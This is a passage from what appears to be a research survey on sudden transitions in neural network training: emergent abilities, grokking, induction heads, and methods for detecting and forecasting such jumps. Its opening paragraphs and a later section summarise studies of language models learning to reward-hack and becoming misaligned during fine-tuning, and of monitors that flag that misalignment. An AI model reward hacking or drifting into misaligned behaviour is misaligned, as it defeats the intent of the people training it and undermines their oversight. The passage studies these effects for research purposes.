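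An intervention gives better evidence that the direction matters. Deng, Huang and colleagues first trained the model briefly on clean examples, then allowed later updates only along the main directions of that early change. With one direction, the reward did not reach the hacking level within 400 steps, and with five or ten, the model avoided hacking for the first 200. The restricted models reached peak true scores of 0.52 to 0.54, slightly above ordinary training, so the method did not simply slow all learning. The study is preliminary and covers one model and one loophole.

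Models that score the same on a behavioural test can also differ internally. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found that a feature they associate with a "toxic persona" was more active in the GPT-4o model trained on hacking than in a comparison model, although both scored 0% on the main misalignment test. If this feature rose gradually during fine-tuning and misaligned answers appeared only once it was strong enough, it would be a progress measure like those for parity and modular addition. The researchers compared finished models, so testing this would require measuring the feature at many checkpoints of a run that later became misaligned.

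## Whether the jumps are real, and how hidden stages are found

The previous section described misalignment that sometimes seemed to appear suddenly when researchers plotted it against training steps, but rose smoothly when they plotted it against the loss. A score that gives no credit for partial success can make steady progress look like a jump. Averaging over many examples can do the opposite and hide real jumps, because changes that happen at different times add up to a smooth curve.

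### Scores that give no partial credit

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that models improve steadily with size and that the jump comes from the researcher's choice of metric.

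Suppose the right answer has ten tokens and a model gets each one right with probability p. If a test accepts only a fully correct answer, the model passes with probability p^10.

| Chance of getting one token right | Loss per token (nats) | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.001 |
| 0.7 | 0.36 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.82 |

A large improvement from 0.5 to 0.7 adds less than 3 points to the score, while going from 0.9 to 0.98 adds 47. When the three researchers chose metrics that gave credit for partly correct answers, larger models got steadily more digits right in addition problems, according to Quanta Magazine.

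Partial credit for correct digits doesn't show why a model got a sum wrong, so it doesn't show whether the model is close to being able to add. A model that answers 9,128 when the sum is 1,128 has three of the four digits right but is off by 8,000.

Harsh scoring also cannot produce an arbitrarily steep climb. In the example, the score equals e^(−10ℓ), where ℓ is the loss per token. If ℓ halves with every tenfold increase in computation, computation must grow more than 10,000-fold for the score to rise from 10% to 90%. So harsh scoring can explain a long flat start, but the score can climb within a narrow range of model sizes only if the loss itself falls quickly there.

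The obvious check is to replace the metric and see whether the jump survives. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) did this with checkpoints tested on MMLU and on C-Eval, a similar test in Chinese. One replacement was the probability that the model gave to the right option. The other was the Brier score, which for each question adds up

(yⱼ − ŷⱼ)²

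over the options j, where ŷⱼ is the model's probability for option j and yⱼ is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. With four options, a uniform guess scores 0.75 and a confident right answer scores 0. Both metrics began to improve sharply at the point where accuracy did, once the model's training loss had fallen below a certain value. That is real evidence against a pure scoring artifact. But the horizontal axis was the loss, which changes slowly late in training, so a rise that looks steep on that axis may be spread over many steps.

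Evidence from comparisons across models is mixed too. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* describes a re-analysis of two public leaderboards, covering 1,186 and 4,569 models, that found no sharp transition on any of the twelve benchmarks. But the models differed in architecture and training, so jumps at different sizes in different model families could have averaged out.

*Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a threshold that exists whichever metric is used. A transformer can solve the paper's retrieval task only with a minimum number of layers, which depends on the task's difficulty. Some abilities therefore have a true threshold in size, but the result doesn't show how suddenly a network above the threshold learns the task, or whether such thresholds cause the jumps seen on benchmarks.

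### Runs that succeed or fail by chance

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, disagree with both sides. Using hundreds of random seeds, they trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs fell into two groups, one that could handle the longer sums and one that could not. As the networks grew, the most common score jumped from low to high, but the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually.

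Studies of scaling usually train one model per size, which can make a gradual rise in the chance of success look like a jump. Suppose the chance of success at five increasing sizes is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. With one run per size, there is a 57% chance that the results switch once from failure to success, at a size that depends on luck, and a 41% chance that a larger model fails after a smaller one has succeeded.

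To check that the two groups were not an artifact of scoring, Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure of error. For each sum they took the loss on the token the model found hardest, then averaged over sums:

error = (1/|X|) · Σ maxᵢ L(xᵢ)

The runs still formed two groups. A continuous metric therefore doesn't always smooth a jump away.

They found something similar in language models, using less compute than training many from scratch. They randomly reset the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, and continued training it on news text mixed with MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture. With 5% MMLU questions, most runs scored near 0% because the models did not answer in the multiple-choice format. With 10%, one group of runs stayed near 0% and another reached 25% or more, the level of random guessing. With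 more than 20%, all 80 runs scored at least 25%. At the 10% mixture, the split also appeared in the loss and was statistically significant (p < 0.001). The larger Qwen2.5-1.5B showed no split at this mixture, and all its runs relearned the format.

The MMLU result concerns mainly the answer format, so it may be weak evidence about harder abilities, and resetting two parts of a trained model differs from training from a new start. The addition experiment is cleaner, and it also shows that the size at which a jump appears can differ from the minimum size needed for success. No run succeeded with fewer than three layers (at fixed width) or fewer than two attention heads per layer (at fixed depth), but networks had to be considerably larger before most runs succeeded. Baherwani and colleagues found the same dependence on chance in the smaller Pythia models.

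### Smooth averages made of steps

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) ask how the average loss of language models can fall smoothly as a power of their size if models acquire abilities abruptly. They assume that what a model learns comes in pieces, which they call quanta, such as a fact or a small algorithm, and that a model learns each one either completely or not at all. They also assume that some quanta help on more of the data than others, and that models learn the most useful ones first.

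Suppose that the k-th quantum is useful on a share of examples proportional to k^−(α+1). After a model has learned the first n quanta, the loss it could still remove is proportional to the sum of the remaining shares, which is roughly

n^−α

If each quantum takes up the same number of weights, n grows in proportion to the network's size N, and the excess loss falls as N^−α. If learning a quantum takes a fixed number of relevant examples, n grows only as D^(1/(α+1)), where D is the total number of examples, and the excess loss falls as D^(−α/(α+1)). The same exponent applies to training steps if rarer quanta take proportionally longer to learn.

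Michaud and colleagues built a dataset that satisfies these assumptions. It contains 500 sparse parity tasks, and each task is to compute the parity of its own set of 3 bits out of 100. With α = 0.4, the most common task appears about 6,000 times as often as the rarest. On each task, the loss stayed flat and then dropped. The drops came at different times, roughly from the most common task to the rarest, and the average loss fell smoothly.

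Real text fits the theory of Michaud and colleagues less neatly. In the six smallest of the Pythia models they tested, the average loss fell with an exponent of about 0.083, so doubling the number of weights lowered it by about 6%. The loss on a few tokens dropped at one size, as the theory predicts, but the loss on most tokens improved at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that these tokens depend on several quanta, but a single skill that improves gradually would look the same. Each size also had only one run, so a sharp drop at one size could be the kind of luck that Zhao and colleagues describe.

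The theory also treats quanta as independent, and Liu and colleagues point out that this leaves the dependencies between skills largely unexplored. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) proposes a rival "Domino" model, in which a network learns skills one after another and each takes about the same time. This model predicts the same exponent for model size and training time, while the quantization model predicts a smaller one for time. The paper describes the Domino prediction as closer to published results but does not claim that it fully describes them. The difference is hard to measure, since for a size exponent of 0.083 the quantization model predicts a time exponent of 0.077 and the Domino model predicts 0.083.

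Under both models, abrupt learning can produce a smooth average. But many gradual improvements also add up to a smooth curve, so researchers have to break a particular average into its parts to find out whether it hides jumps.

### Taking the loss apart

Grouping examples by task is one way to do that, but *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) notes that a jump on one task could come from either a single reusable computation or several partial ones. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) addresses this by splitting the loss on each token among directions in which the weights move. Its method, POLCA, has three steps.

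1. **Choose the directions.** At regular intervals during training, compute the direction in weight space along which the loss curves most steeply, leaving out the directions already chosen. Afterwards, discard any direction along which the average loss rose over the run, since it probably reflects oscillation and not learning.
2. **Divide up each example's loss.** Between two checkpoints, the part of the change that belongs to direction b is approximately the slope of that example's loss along b, multiplied by the distance the weights moved along b:

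   ⟨b, ∇L(x; θₜ)⟩ · ⟨b, θₜ₊₁ − θₜ⟩

If the loss on a token falls by 2 nats per unit of movement along direction b and the weights move 0.05 units along it, b accounts for a drop of 0.1 nats. A small correction allows for curvature. A running total of these changes gives one curve for each pair of token and direction. A clustering program then groups tokens with similarly shaped curves, separately for each direction, so a token can belong to different groups along different directions.

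Kangaslahti and colleagues tested POLCA on a transformer with about 9 million weights that learned to add three-digit numbers. To predict a digit, the network must identify its column and whether a 1 carries over from the column to the right. Grouping the ordinary loss curves of the output tokens separated the columns reasonably well, because the network learned them at different times, but it did not separate the tokens that need a carry from those that do not.

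| How the researchers split the loss | Share of carries in the purest carry group | Groups with a late breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| No split (ordinary loss) | 51% | 0% |
| By individual weight | 79% | 2% |
| By random directions | 90% | 3% |
| POLCA | 97% | 36% |

With random digits, a carry reaches the tens column in 45% of sums and the hundreds column in 49.5%, so 51% is hardly better than chance. Of the carry tokens that the program assigned to any group, about 74% were in the 97% group. The loss on these tokens along this direction changed at a time when their ordinary loss curves looked much smoother.

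The result looks stronger than it is because the researchers tuned the clustering on this same task and reported the best group among all the directions, and they could identify that group only because they knew what a carry was. In the last column, a breakthrough counts as late if its sharpest upturn in the rate of change comes, on average, after step 1,000, when the overall loss had flattened. Like the rule that Chen and colleagues used for BERT, this one dates a change without showing that it was abrupt, so the 36% is evidence only of learning late in training.

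Random directions recovered the carry almost as well as high-curvature directions did, but hardly any of the late learning. The choice of high-curvature directions therefore matters mainly for recovering what the model learns after the loss flattens.

The English experiment had no known correct answers to check the results against. Kangaslahti and colleagues trained a 40-million-weight transformer on Wikipedia and kept 26 of 30 directions. In 22 of them, at least one group had a simple grammatical description. One group contained predictions of "to" and "from" after a sentence's first clause. Along another direction, the loss on noun phrases that rename the noun before them moved opposite to the loss on similar phrases in lists. The ordinary loss curves of these groups were smooth. The researchers based the labels on parts of speech and refined them by hand, so the labels show that the groups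 are coherent but don't show that the network learned each one as a unit.

POLCA has so far worked only on small models with closely spaced checkpoints. Finding the directions takes a lot of compute in a large model, and the public checkpoints of models like Pythia are much further apart.

### Measuring how much freedom the weights have

The local learning coefficient, which Carroll and colleagues used to explain why a general solution gives way to a specialized one, requires no list of tokens or skills. It measures how quickly the supply of good weights runs out as one demands a lower loss. Start at a minimum w\* of the loss and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is at most ε above the minimum. As ε shrinks,

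V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (ln 1/ε)^(m−1)

where λ is the local learning coefficient, c is a constant and m is a whole number, equal to 1 in simple cases. The table shows three networks with two weights each.

| Loss near the minimum | Volume left when ε falls a hundredfold | λ |
|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | 1/100 | 1 |
| w₁², with w₂ irrelevant | 1/10 | 1/2 |
| w₁⁴, with w₂ irrelevant | about 1/3 | 1/4 |

All three networks have two weights, but the third behaves as if it had far fewer, because many different settings work almost equally well. An ordinary bowl-shaped minimum in d dimensions has λ = d/2, and a lower λ means a more degenerate, or simpler, solution.

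Nobody can compute this volume directly for millions of weights. The usual estimate comes from a random walk that starts at w\*, tends to move towards low loss and has a term that keeps it nearby. If the loss stays low along the walk, λ is low. In symbols,

λ̂ = nβ · (average loss along the walk − loss at w\*)

where n is the number of examples and β sets how strongly the walk favours low loss. In theory λ exists only at a minimum, and a network in the middle of training is usually not at one. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, report stable estimates throughout training if the walk stays close enough to its starting point.

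They followed two transformers, one a language model with two attention layers and about 3 million weights, and the other a model with about 50,000 weights that learned linear regression from examples in its context. They divided each run wherever the curve of λ̂ levelled off. They therefore use "stage" to mean a period of change between two pauses, whereas elsewhere it has meant a steady period between two changes.

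| Network | Steps | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 0 to 900 | Predicts from the current token alone |
| | 900 to 6,500 | Uses position and learns common sequences of three and four tokens |
| | 6,500 to 8,500 | Previous-token heads form; λ̂ falls |
| | 8,500 to 17,000 | Induction heads form and in-context learning improves |
| | After 17,000 | Nothing significant found |
| Regression | 0 to 1,000 | Gives the best answer that ignores the context |
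| | 1,000 to 40,000 | Learns to use the examples in the context |
| | 40,000 to 320,000 (two stages) | Gets worse on unusually large inputs; λ̂ falls |
| | After 320,000 | Nothing significant found |

The regression network's third and fourth stages are the best example of change that the loss does not show. The ordinary test loss slowly improved, as did performance on typical inputs, while performance on unusually large inputs got worse. At the same time, many of the weights in the network's final normalization layer went to zero. Hoogland and colleagues think this explains part of the fall in λ̂, since the output no longer depended on many other weights.

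Eight of the ten stages matched a change in behaviour or structure. The match is suggestive, but the researchers looked for changes after they had divided the runs, and anyone who takes enough measurements will usually find something that changes in any long stretch of training. Runs with other seeds divided similarly. Hessian-based measures did not show the stage boundaries in the regression network. Hoogland and colleagues leave to future work the question of whether changes in λ cause changes in structure.

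The stages in which λ̂ falls are also hard to explain in theory, because in deep linear networks and in the Bayesian account each transition leads to a more complex solution. A network that became simpler at the same loss would fit the Bayesian formula, but Hoogland and colleagues regard a full explanation as an open problem.

### Looking for stages in the path of the weights

Researchers can also study the path the weights take during training. Xu (2026), in *Optimizer-Induced Low-Dimensional Drift and Transverse Dynamics in Transformer Training*, recorded 51 checkpoints of a 51-million-weight transformer trained on short stories, with two random seeds. In every layer, a single direction accounted for 78 to 81% of the squared distance the weights had moved from their starting point.

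A random walk with equal steps in a very high-dimensional space would also put 8/π², or 81%, of its squared distance along one direction, so that concentration alone is not evidence of structure. Hoogland and colleagues note that Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein warned in 2018 about drawing conclusions from projections of this kind.

Xu also measured how the path changed direction. Its main direction during the first 4,000 steps was about 71° from its main direction afterwards. The turn came around step 4,000, when Xu doubled the weight of one part of the loss, and it was continuous, with no corner that would mark an abrupt transition. The structure also disappeared when Xu used SGD instead of AdamW, the optimizer of the main experiment. In these runs, then, the path reflected the training recipe at least as much as any stage of learning.

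### Comparing the text that checkpoints produce

The output of a language model is a probability distribution over texts, which one can compare between checkpoints without deciding in advance what to test. Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues (2024), in *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models*, took the L checkpoints before a given moment and the L checkpoints after it, and sampled text from both groups. For each text, they calculated the probability that it came from the group that actually produced it. The score is the average of

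2P − 1

over the samples, where P is this probability. A score of 0 means that the two groups write identically, and a score of 1 that one could always tell them apart. If a text has probability 0.3 before the moment and 0.1 after it, P is 0.75 for the earlier group. A peak in the score marks a quick change.

The method works on anything that can vary, so Arnold and colleagues first tried varying the number in a prompt that asked whether it was larger than 42. An instruction-tuned model's score correctly peaked at 42, and the base models' scores were flat. When the prompt was just a number, Pythia models' scores peaked between 2020 and 2021, probably because their tokenizer splits numbers from 2021 upwards into two tokens. So the method can detect a sharp change in output that has nothing to do with ability.

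Pythia's training checkpoints, which were 1,000 steps apart, gave little evidence of transitions. With L = 6, the output changed fastest at the very beginning, and its rate of change peaked again around step 80,000, about when the weights of one layer changed quickly. With L = 1 and very short prompts, there were clear peaks near steps 20,000, 40,000 and 80,000. But at each of these, a single checkpoint behaved differently and the next one returned almost to the earlier behaviour, so the peaks came from outliers rather than transitions to a new stage. Anyone who finds a jump in public checkpoints could easily run the same test as Arnold and colleagues, who compared the checkpoints on either side of a suspicious one.

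### Gaps in the spectrum of updates

Xu (2026), in *Spectral Edge Dynamics*, applies the idea of a separating eigenvalue to weight updates. The method takes a short window of successive updates, often ten, and computes the singular values of the matrix they form. These measure how much of the recent movement lies along each of its main directions. Xu claims that abrupt transitions happen when a gap between neighbouring singular values opens or closes.

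The main evidence comes from small networks that grok on modular arithmetic, bracket matching and translating commands into actions. In all 24 runs with weight decay, the gap between the second and third values shrank before the network grokked, by a factor of about 40 on average in modular arithmetic. Only one of the 24 runs without weight decay grokked.

The 24 out of 24 result is weaker than it looks, because every run with weight decay grokked. Weight decay may shrink the gap and cause grokking separately, and a convincing test would need runs with weight decay that never grokked. On the bracket and command tasks, the gap also shrank in runs that never grokked, though more gradually. On these tasks, a gap opened in the weight matrices themselves mostly after the networks had succeeded.

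The evidence from language models is weaker still. In the 51-million-weight model, the gap correlated most strongly with the loss (0.67) when it lagged the loss by about five windows, so changes in the gap followed learning. A test of one predicted rule for how the gap shrinks was inconclusive, with a correlation of 0.08. Xu also defines the relevant gap in two ways, and one picks whichever gap correlates best with the loss, which makes a good correlation easier to find. All these runs come from a single researcher, and the grokking experiments used three seeds per task.

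### Four tests, applied to the earlier cases

These results suggest four questions to ask of any reported jump:

- Does it survive a continuous metric, such as the loss on the relevant tokens?
- Does it stay short when the checkpoints are closer together?
- Does something inside the network change at the same time?
- Does it get sharper as the network or the task grows?

The table applies them to cases from earlier sections, using the experiments described there.

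| Case | Continuous metric | Closer checkpoints | Inside the network | Sharper with size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse parity | Jump remains | Jump remains | Gradual growth beforehand | Yes, with longer inputs |
| Grokking on modular addition | Jump remains | Drop spreads over thousands of epochs | Gradual growth beforehand | Not tested |
| Induction heads | Jump remains | Too few in the largest models | Attention score rises in the same window | Not tested |
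| Grammar in BERT | Jump remains in the loss | Loss falls over about 10,000 steps | Attention score jumps first | Not tested |
| Reinforcement learning on DELTA problems | Not tested | Jump remains | Not measured | Not tested |
| Misalignment after fine-tuning | Smooth against the loss | Too coarse in some studies | Sharp turn in the weights that need not match behaviour | Not tested |

The metric argument barely weakens the classic cases, because their jumps appear in the loss. It matters more for benchmark scores and for reinforcement learning, where success usually means passing every test. On the DELTA problems, researchers could have tracked the probability the model assigned to a known correct program, which might have risen steadily throughout the plateau.

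The formation of induction heads looks less abrupt when checkpoints are closer together. In the language model that Hoogland and colleagues trained, the circuit formed over two stages that together lasted 10,500 steps, longer than the 6,500 steps before them. The score of any one head may have risen much faster, but the whole circuit did not form abruptly, if "abruptly" means in a short time compared with the training before it.

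Internal quantities do not always jump when behaviour does. On sparse parity and modular addition, the new solution grows steadily while the loss is flat, so the jump is real in behaviour but not in the mechanism. In BERT, the measured internal structure also appeared suddenly, though something unmeasured may have grown before it. Several measurements changing together are convincing evidence of a real jump only if they are independent. Hong and Hong argue that simultaneous shifts in their Shakespeare model's word lengths, vocabulary and word statistics answer the objection that the choice of metric creates the jump. But they computed all of these from the same generated text, so a single change in how the model writes would move them all.

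Researchers have rarely tested whether jumps in training get sharper as the system grows, although this test separates a true phase transition from a quick but smooth change. Deep linear networks and the student–teacher model fail the test, while the network that Barak and colleagues designed for sparse parity passes it as the inputs get longer.

Running this test on language models would take several seeds at each size, and averaging their curves can hide the jumps. If each run jumps within 100 steps, but at different times spread over 2,000 steps, the average curve climbs over about 2,000 steps and looks gradual at every size. Measuring the length of the climb in each run and then averaging the lengths avoids this problem. It also keeps runs that never jump from looking like slow learners.

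## Predicting a transition before it happens

The tests in the previous section apply to finished runs, where researchers already know that something changed and roughly when. A forecast must be made before the transition, and it is useful only if researchers can measure its accuracy.

Scoring needs a stated event, such as the first step at which a model predicts repeated text at least 2 nats better than new text. The lead time is then

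lead = t(event) − t(alarm)

Among runs in which the ability never arrives, the false-alarm rate is the share in which the alarm goes off anyway. A forecast should also include a range of steps in which the event should fall, and a record of how often such ranges have contained the event. Leaving out any of these makes success too easy. An alarm that goes off at step 1 of every run has the longest possible lead but a false-alarm rate of 100%. An alarm that goes off during the jump itself can rank runs perfectly by when the jump occurs without giving any warning.

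Researchers identified many published warning signals only after the transitions had happened. In an experiment with an image network, *Feature Lottery?* (2026) found that an internal measure shifted within 25 batches of a change in training, while the difference in loss was still within the noise. But the paper states that its lead times depend on thresholds chosen after the fact and on one random seed per condition. In one of the two cases, the early signal preceded an improvement rather than a failure.

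### A timing law for induction heads

The earliest possible forecast uses only the settings of a run, before training starts. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, derived one for the attention heads that continue repeated text. They trained GPT-2-style models on a billion tokens of web text, varying the batch size B (sequences per update) and the context size C (tokens per sequence). For each model they plotted the best prefix-matching score of any head over training and fitted three straight segments to the curve, one for the flat start, one for the rise and one for the plateau. The event is the point where the first segment meets the second, so it marks the start of the rise. The number of updates before it is about

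U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62)

Pythia models train with B = 1,024 and C = 2,048. The numerator is about 574,000 and the denominator about 13.0 × 113, which gives 390 updates. Each update covers 1,024 × 2,048 tokens, or about 2.1 million, so the heads should begin to form after about 0.8 billion tokens. Doubling the batch size cuts the number of updates by 23% but raises the number of tokens by 55%, because each update uses twice as many.

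The formula has no term for model size. When Aoyama and colleagues included one, its coefficient was almost zero (−0.003, p = 0.97) across models from 50 million to 6.9 billion parameters. This agrees with earlier evidence that induction heads form at similar points in models of very different sizes. But the four largest models in the fit are all Pythia models with identical batch and context sizes and widely spaced checkpoints, so a modest effect of size could have gone unnoticed.

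Across the 35 models, predicted and observed token counts correlated at 0.986. This overstates the law's accuracy, since both counts include the factor B × C. A better test is to fit the law to 28 of the models and predict the number of updates for the other seven. Over five such splits, the law explained between 77% and 93% of the variance. The law may stop working at large context sizes, where finding the right earlier token gets harder. In some runs with the longest contexts, the heads seemed to form later instead of earlier.

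Howe dates Pythia's jump to about 2.1 billion tokens, more than twice the law's figure. The two numbers mark different moments, because Howe uses the first checkpoint at which a model's copy advantage, its gain from being able to copy a repeated sequence, reaches 2 nats. Pythia has no checkpoints between 1.07 and 2.1 billion tokens, so a jump at 1.2 billion would also be recorded at 2.1 billion. The definitions may not account for the whole gap, however. At 1.07 billion tokens the induction score was still only 0.019, so the rise had hardly begun, and the law seems to be early by about a quarter or more. An error of that size is not surprising in a formula that covers 500 to 2 million tokens per update.

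Aoyama and colleagues also asked whether the heads form at all, which depends on how often text repeats itself. Let P_A be the share of tokens that have already occurred in the context, and P_B the share of those that are followed by the same token as before. In models trained on artificial text with a context of 64 tokens, the boundary between forming and not forming was close to

P_B = 0.156 · P_A^(−0.378)

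If 10% of tokens are repeats, about 37% of those repeats must be followed by the same token as before. If half are repeats, 20% is enough. So how reliably the same token follows a repeat matters more than how often tokens repeat.

### Forecasting individual runs

The timing law predicts the same transition time for every run with the same settings, but the actual time varies between runs. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers, identical except for their random seeds, on an artificial language in which sequences sometimes repeat. The transformers learned to copy at steps ranging from 5,650 to 7,400. Predicting the middle of that range for every run would give errors of up to 13%.

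To do better, Howe tracked the previous-token head, the first half of the induction circuit, and raised an alarm when the best such head in the first layer reached a score of 0.10. Alarm times and event times had a rank correlation of 0.977, and the median lead was 975 steps, about 15% of the steps from the start of training to the event. The best training-loss threshold, chosen in hindsight, had the same rank correlation but a median lead of only 50 steps.

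Howe used the first 15 runs to measure how far the event fell from a point 975 steps after the alarm, and set a prediction interval from those errors. The interval extended 150 steps on either side of that point and contained the event in all of the other 15 runs.

Testing for false alarms requires runs in which the ability cannot develop. Howe created ten by removing all repetition from the language and five by using a single-layer model, which cannot implement the standard induction circuit. The alarm did not go off in any of the 15. But in this language the previous-token head is useful only for copying, so training did not favor it in runs that could not learn to copy.

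Howe therefore designed a second language in which the next token depends partly on the previous one, so a previous-token head helps even without repetition. In this language, the plain alarm went off in all ten runs where copying was impossible. The fix was to also require the first slight improvement in copying behaviour at the same checkpoint.

| Alarm | False alarms, first language | False alarms, second language | Rank correlation | Median lead |
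|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token head | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0.977 (first language) | 975 steps |
| Previous-token head and early copying | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 1.000 (second language) | 1,900 steps |

The combined alarm depends on knowing how the circuit works. Early copying alone also gave some false alarms, and in the first language its gradual rise gave no information about when the transition would happen.

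Three blind tests followed, with the rule fixed before the runs existed. The interval was right in 10 of 10 runs of a wider model with less repetition, and in 9 of 10 runs on a language with different statistics. Between the second and third tests, Howe found that the 975-step offset was not general. Halving the learning rate made the gap between alarm and event 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long. What stayed roughly constant over 80 runs was the ratio, with the alarm coming at about 84% of the time to the event. The new rule was

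event between 1.11 and 1.36 times the alarm step

The rule held in all five runs of the third test, which used a new learning rate. It needs a wide interval to hold this generally. For an alarm at step 5,500, it gives a range from about 6,100 to 7,500, nearly as wide as the spread among the original 30 runs. The rule is therefore most useful when the settings have changed and the old timings no longer apply.

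The learning rate is also a problem for Aoyama and colleagues' timing law, which has no term for it. They used the same peak learning rate in every model they trained themselves.

### Evidence from public models

In Howe's tests on five Pythia runs, the previous-token score was already 0.37 at 1.07 billion tokens, when copying was absent. By the next checkpoint, the copy advantage had reached 9.7 nats. The previous-token score also rose before copying appeared in OLMo and OLMo-2, two generations of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. An OLMo model had a score of 0.43 at 8 billion tokens but didn't cross the copying threshold until 12 billion. An OLMo-2 model had a score of 0.22 and no copying at 1 billion tokens, and first showed copying at the 21-billion-token checkpoint.

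These cases support the order of the two steps, but they are much weaker evidence about lead time, because the gaps partly reflect when the developers saved checkpoints. They also can't be used to test forecasts for individual runs, because each of these configurations has one run, and the five Pythia runs all jumped at the same checkpoint.

The OLMo result is hard to reconcile with the timing law. According to Aoyama and colleagues, OLMo's first regular checkpoint, at step 1,000, comes after about 4 billion tokens, or about 4 million per update. If the context is 2,048 tokens, the rise should start at about 1.2 billion tokens under the law, but the copy advantage was only 0.71 nats at 8 billion. The rise may have started early and been slow, or OLMo's learning rate may have delayed it. Nobody has yet fitted the law to OLMo models.

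Howe's single-author preprint covers one ability in small models, and other researchers had already worked out the mechanism behind it. Howe recorded the predictions in a public repository before the tests, but no outside body registered them. The false-alarm rate is less certain than the word "certified" in the paper's title suggests. The correctly built alarm stayed silent in all 33 blocked runs, but an alarm with a true false-alarm rate of 5% would stay silent in all 33 runs 18% of the time.

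### Warnings of grokking

Grokking is a natural target for forecasts because waiting for it takes a long time and a lot of compute. In *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023) trained two-layer transformers on modular addition and on composing permutations of five objects. They noticed that networks that later succeeded on unseen examples tended to have learning curves that oscillated early in training. To measure the oscillation, they filtered out the slow trend in the training loss over the first 400 steps and computed the energy of the remaining signal L(t), roughly the sum of L(t)² over those steps.

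They repeated this over a grid of learning rates and weight-decay strengths, training on half of the examples. The map of early oscillation resembled the map of accuracy on unseen examples after 10,000 steps. If the resemblance holds up, a researcher could abandon unpromising settings after 4% of the training steps.

This forecast covers whether grokking will occur, not when, and the two maps are compared visually. Notsawo and colleagues also report that large learning rates increase the oscillations without necessarily producing grokking, which can cause false alarms. Since the learning rate and weight decay are known before training starts, the oscillations would be useful to measure only if they predicted grokking better than those two numbers do.

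Later work has tried to predict when a transition will happen. *ILDR* (2026) uses a measure of how well a network's internal activity separates the possible answers. In one experiment, this measure rose at step 3,800, and the network grokked 1,300 steps later, at step 5,100. The size of the weights, a common alternative, changed only at step 5,500, while Grokfast, another rival signal, gave a warning at step 3,100. This experiment doesn't show how ILDR's measure would behave in a run without grokking.

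*Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026) reports both lead time and false alarms, on seeds not used to build the alarm. Lowering the threshold gave earlier warnings but more false alarms, while raising it led to late warnings or missed transitions. The test set had only 5 runs that grokked and 12 that didn't, so one false alarm changes the false-alarm rate by about 8 percentage points and one miss changes the detection rate by 20.

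In 2026, Hennick and Corlouer published spectral warning signals for four kinds of transition, using a quantity modelled on heat capacity in physics. According to Howe, they reported no lead times or false-alarm rates. In Howe's own experiments, a spectral signal that needed no knowledge of the task seemed to warn of grokking 34,200 steps ahead, but it gave false alarms on new runs that could not grok. It was responding mostly to changes Howe had made to the training rather than to the approach of grokking.

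A forecaster that works well can fail when the training recipe changes. Howe combined several signals into a forecaster that warned of grokking 10,400 steps ahead, about 60% of the delay, with no false alarms on runs where grokking was blocked. When Howe fitted a forecaster of this kind to ordinary runs and tested it on runs with the weights held at a fixed size, its median lead fell to zero. The change disrupted the signals that had kept false alarms down in ordinary training.

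*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) comes closer to detecting misalignment during fine-tuning than to forecasting it. A statistical model estimated the rate of misaligned answers at each checkpoint, and an alarm went off when the estimate reached 6%. In the 24 runs where the alarm went off and the actual rate crossed the threshold, the alarm came before the crossing in 4, at the same step in 16 and after it in 4. There were only five false positives, all from runs that later crossed the threshold. A monitor like this can replace a resource-intensive behavioural test, but it usually gives developers no extra time.

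### Predicting larger models from smaller ones

The forecasts discussed so far concern a single training run. A developer planning a larger model wants to know what it will be able to do, even when existing models score no better than chance.

*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* gets around the flat scores by training weak models briefly on the task itself. After fine-tuning, the rise in accuracy begins in weaker models, and more fine-tuning examples move it further. The researchers describe accuracy as flat until the pretraining loss L falls below a value E, then rising in a straight line:

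accuracy = A · max(E − L, 0) + B

The starting point E depends on the number of fine-tuning examples D:

E(D) = k · (ln D)^α + c

They fit all the constants to weak models fine-tuned on different amounts of data. They then set D, the amount of data, to the few examples in an ordinary prompt and solve for E, the loss at which a model should begin to do the task without fine-tuning.

To test the law, they fitted it to checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter model and compared its forecasts with the real starting points in models of 7 and 13 billion parameters. All four forecasts were within 0.1 nats of the real values. The method's lead time varied.

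| Benchmark | What it tests | Extra training compute over which the forecast held |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Knowledge, multiple choice | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 3.9 times |
| CoLA | Whether a sentence is grammatical | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday reasoning | 1.9 times |

The researchers also tried several versions of the formula on these same four benchmarks, so the results are not a blind test. They made only one forecast for models larger than the ones they had, which was that LLaMA 2 models would begin to solve the programming problems in the APPS benchmark at about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. They could not check it because the largest LLaMA 2 model has 70 billion. The predicted starting point is only 0.15 nats below the loss of the 70-billion model, yet reaching it takes more than four times as many parameters. At that scale,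 a forecast that is wrong by 0.1 nats could be wrong by a factor of two or more in model size.

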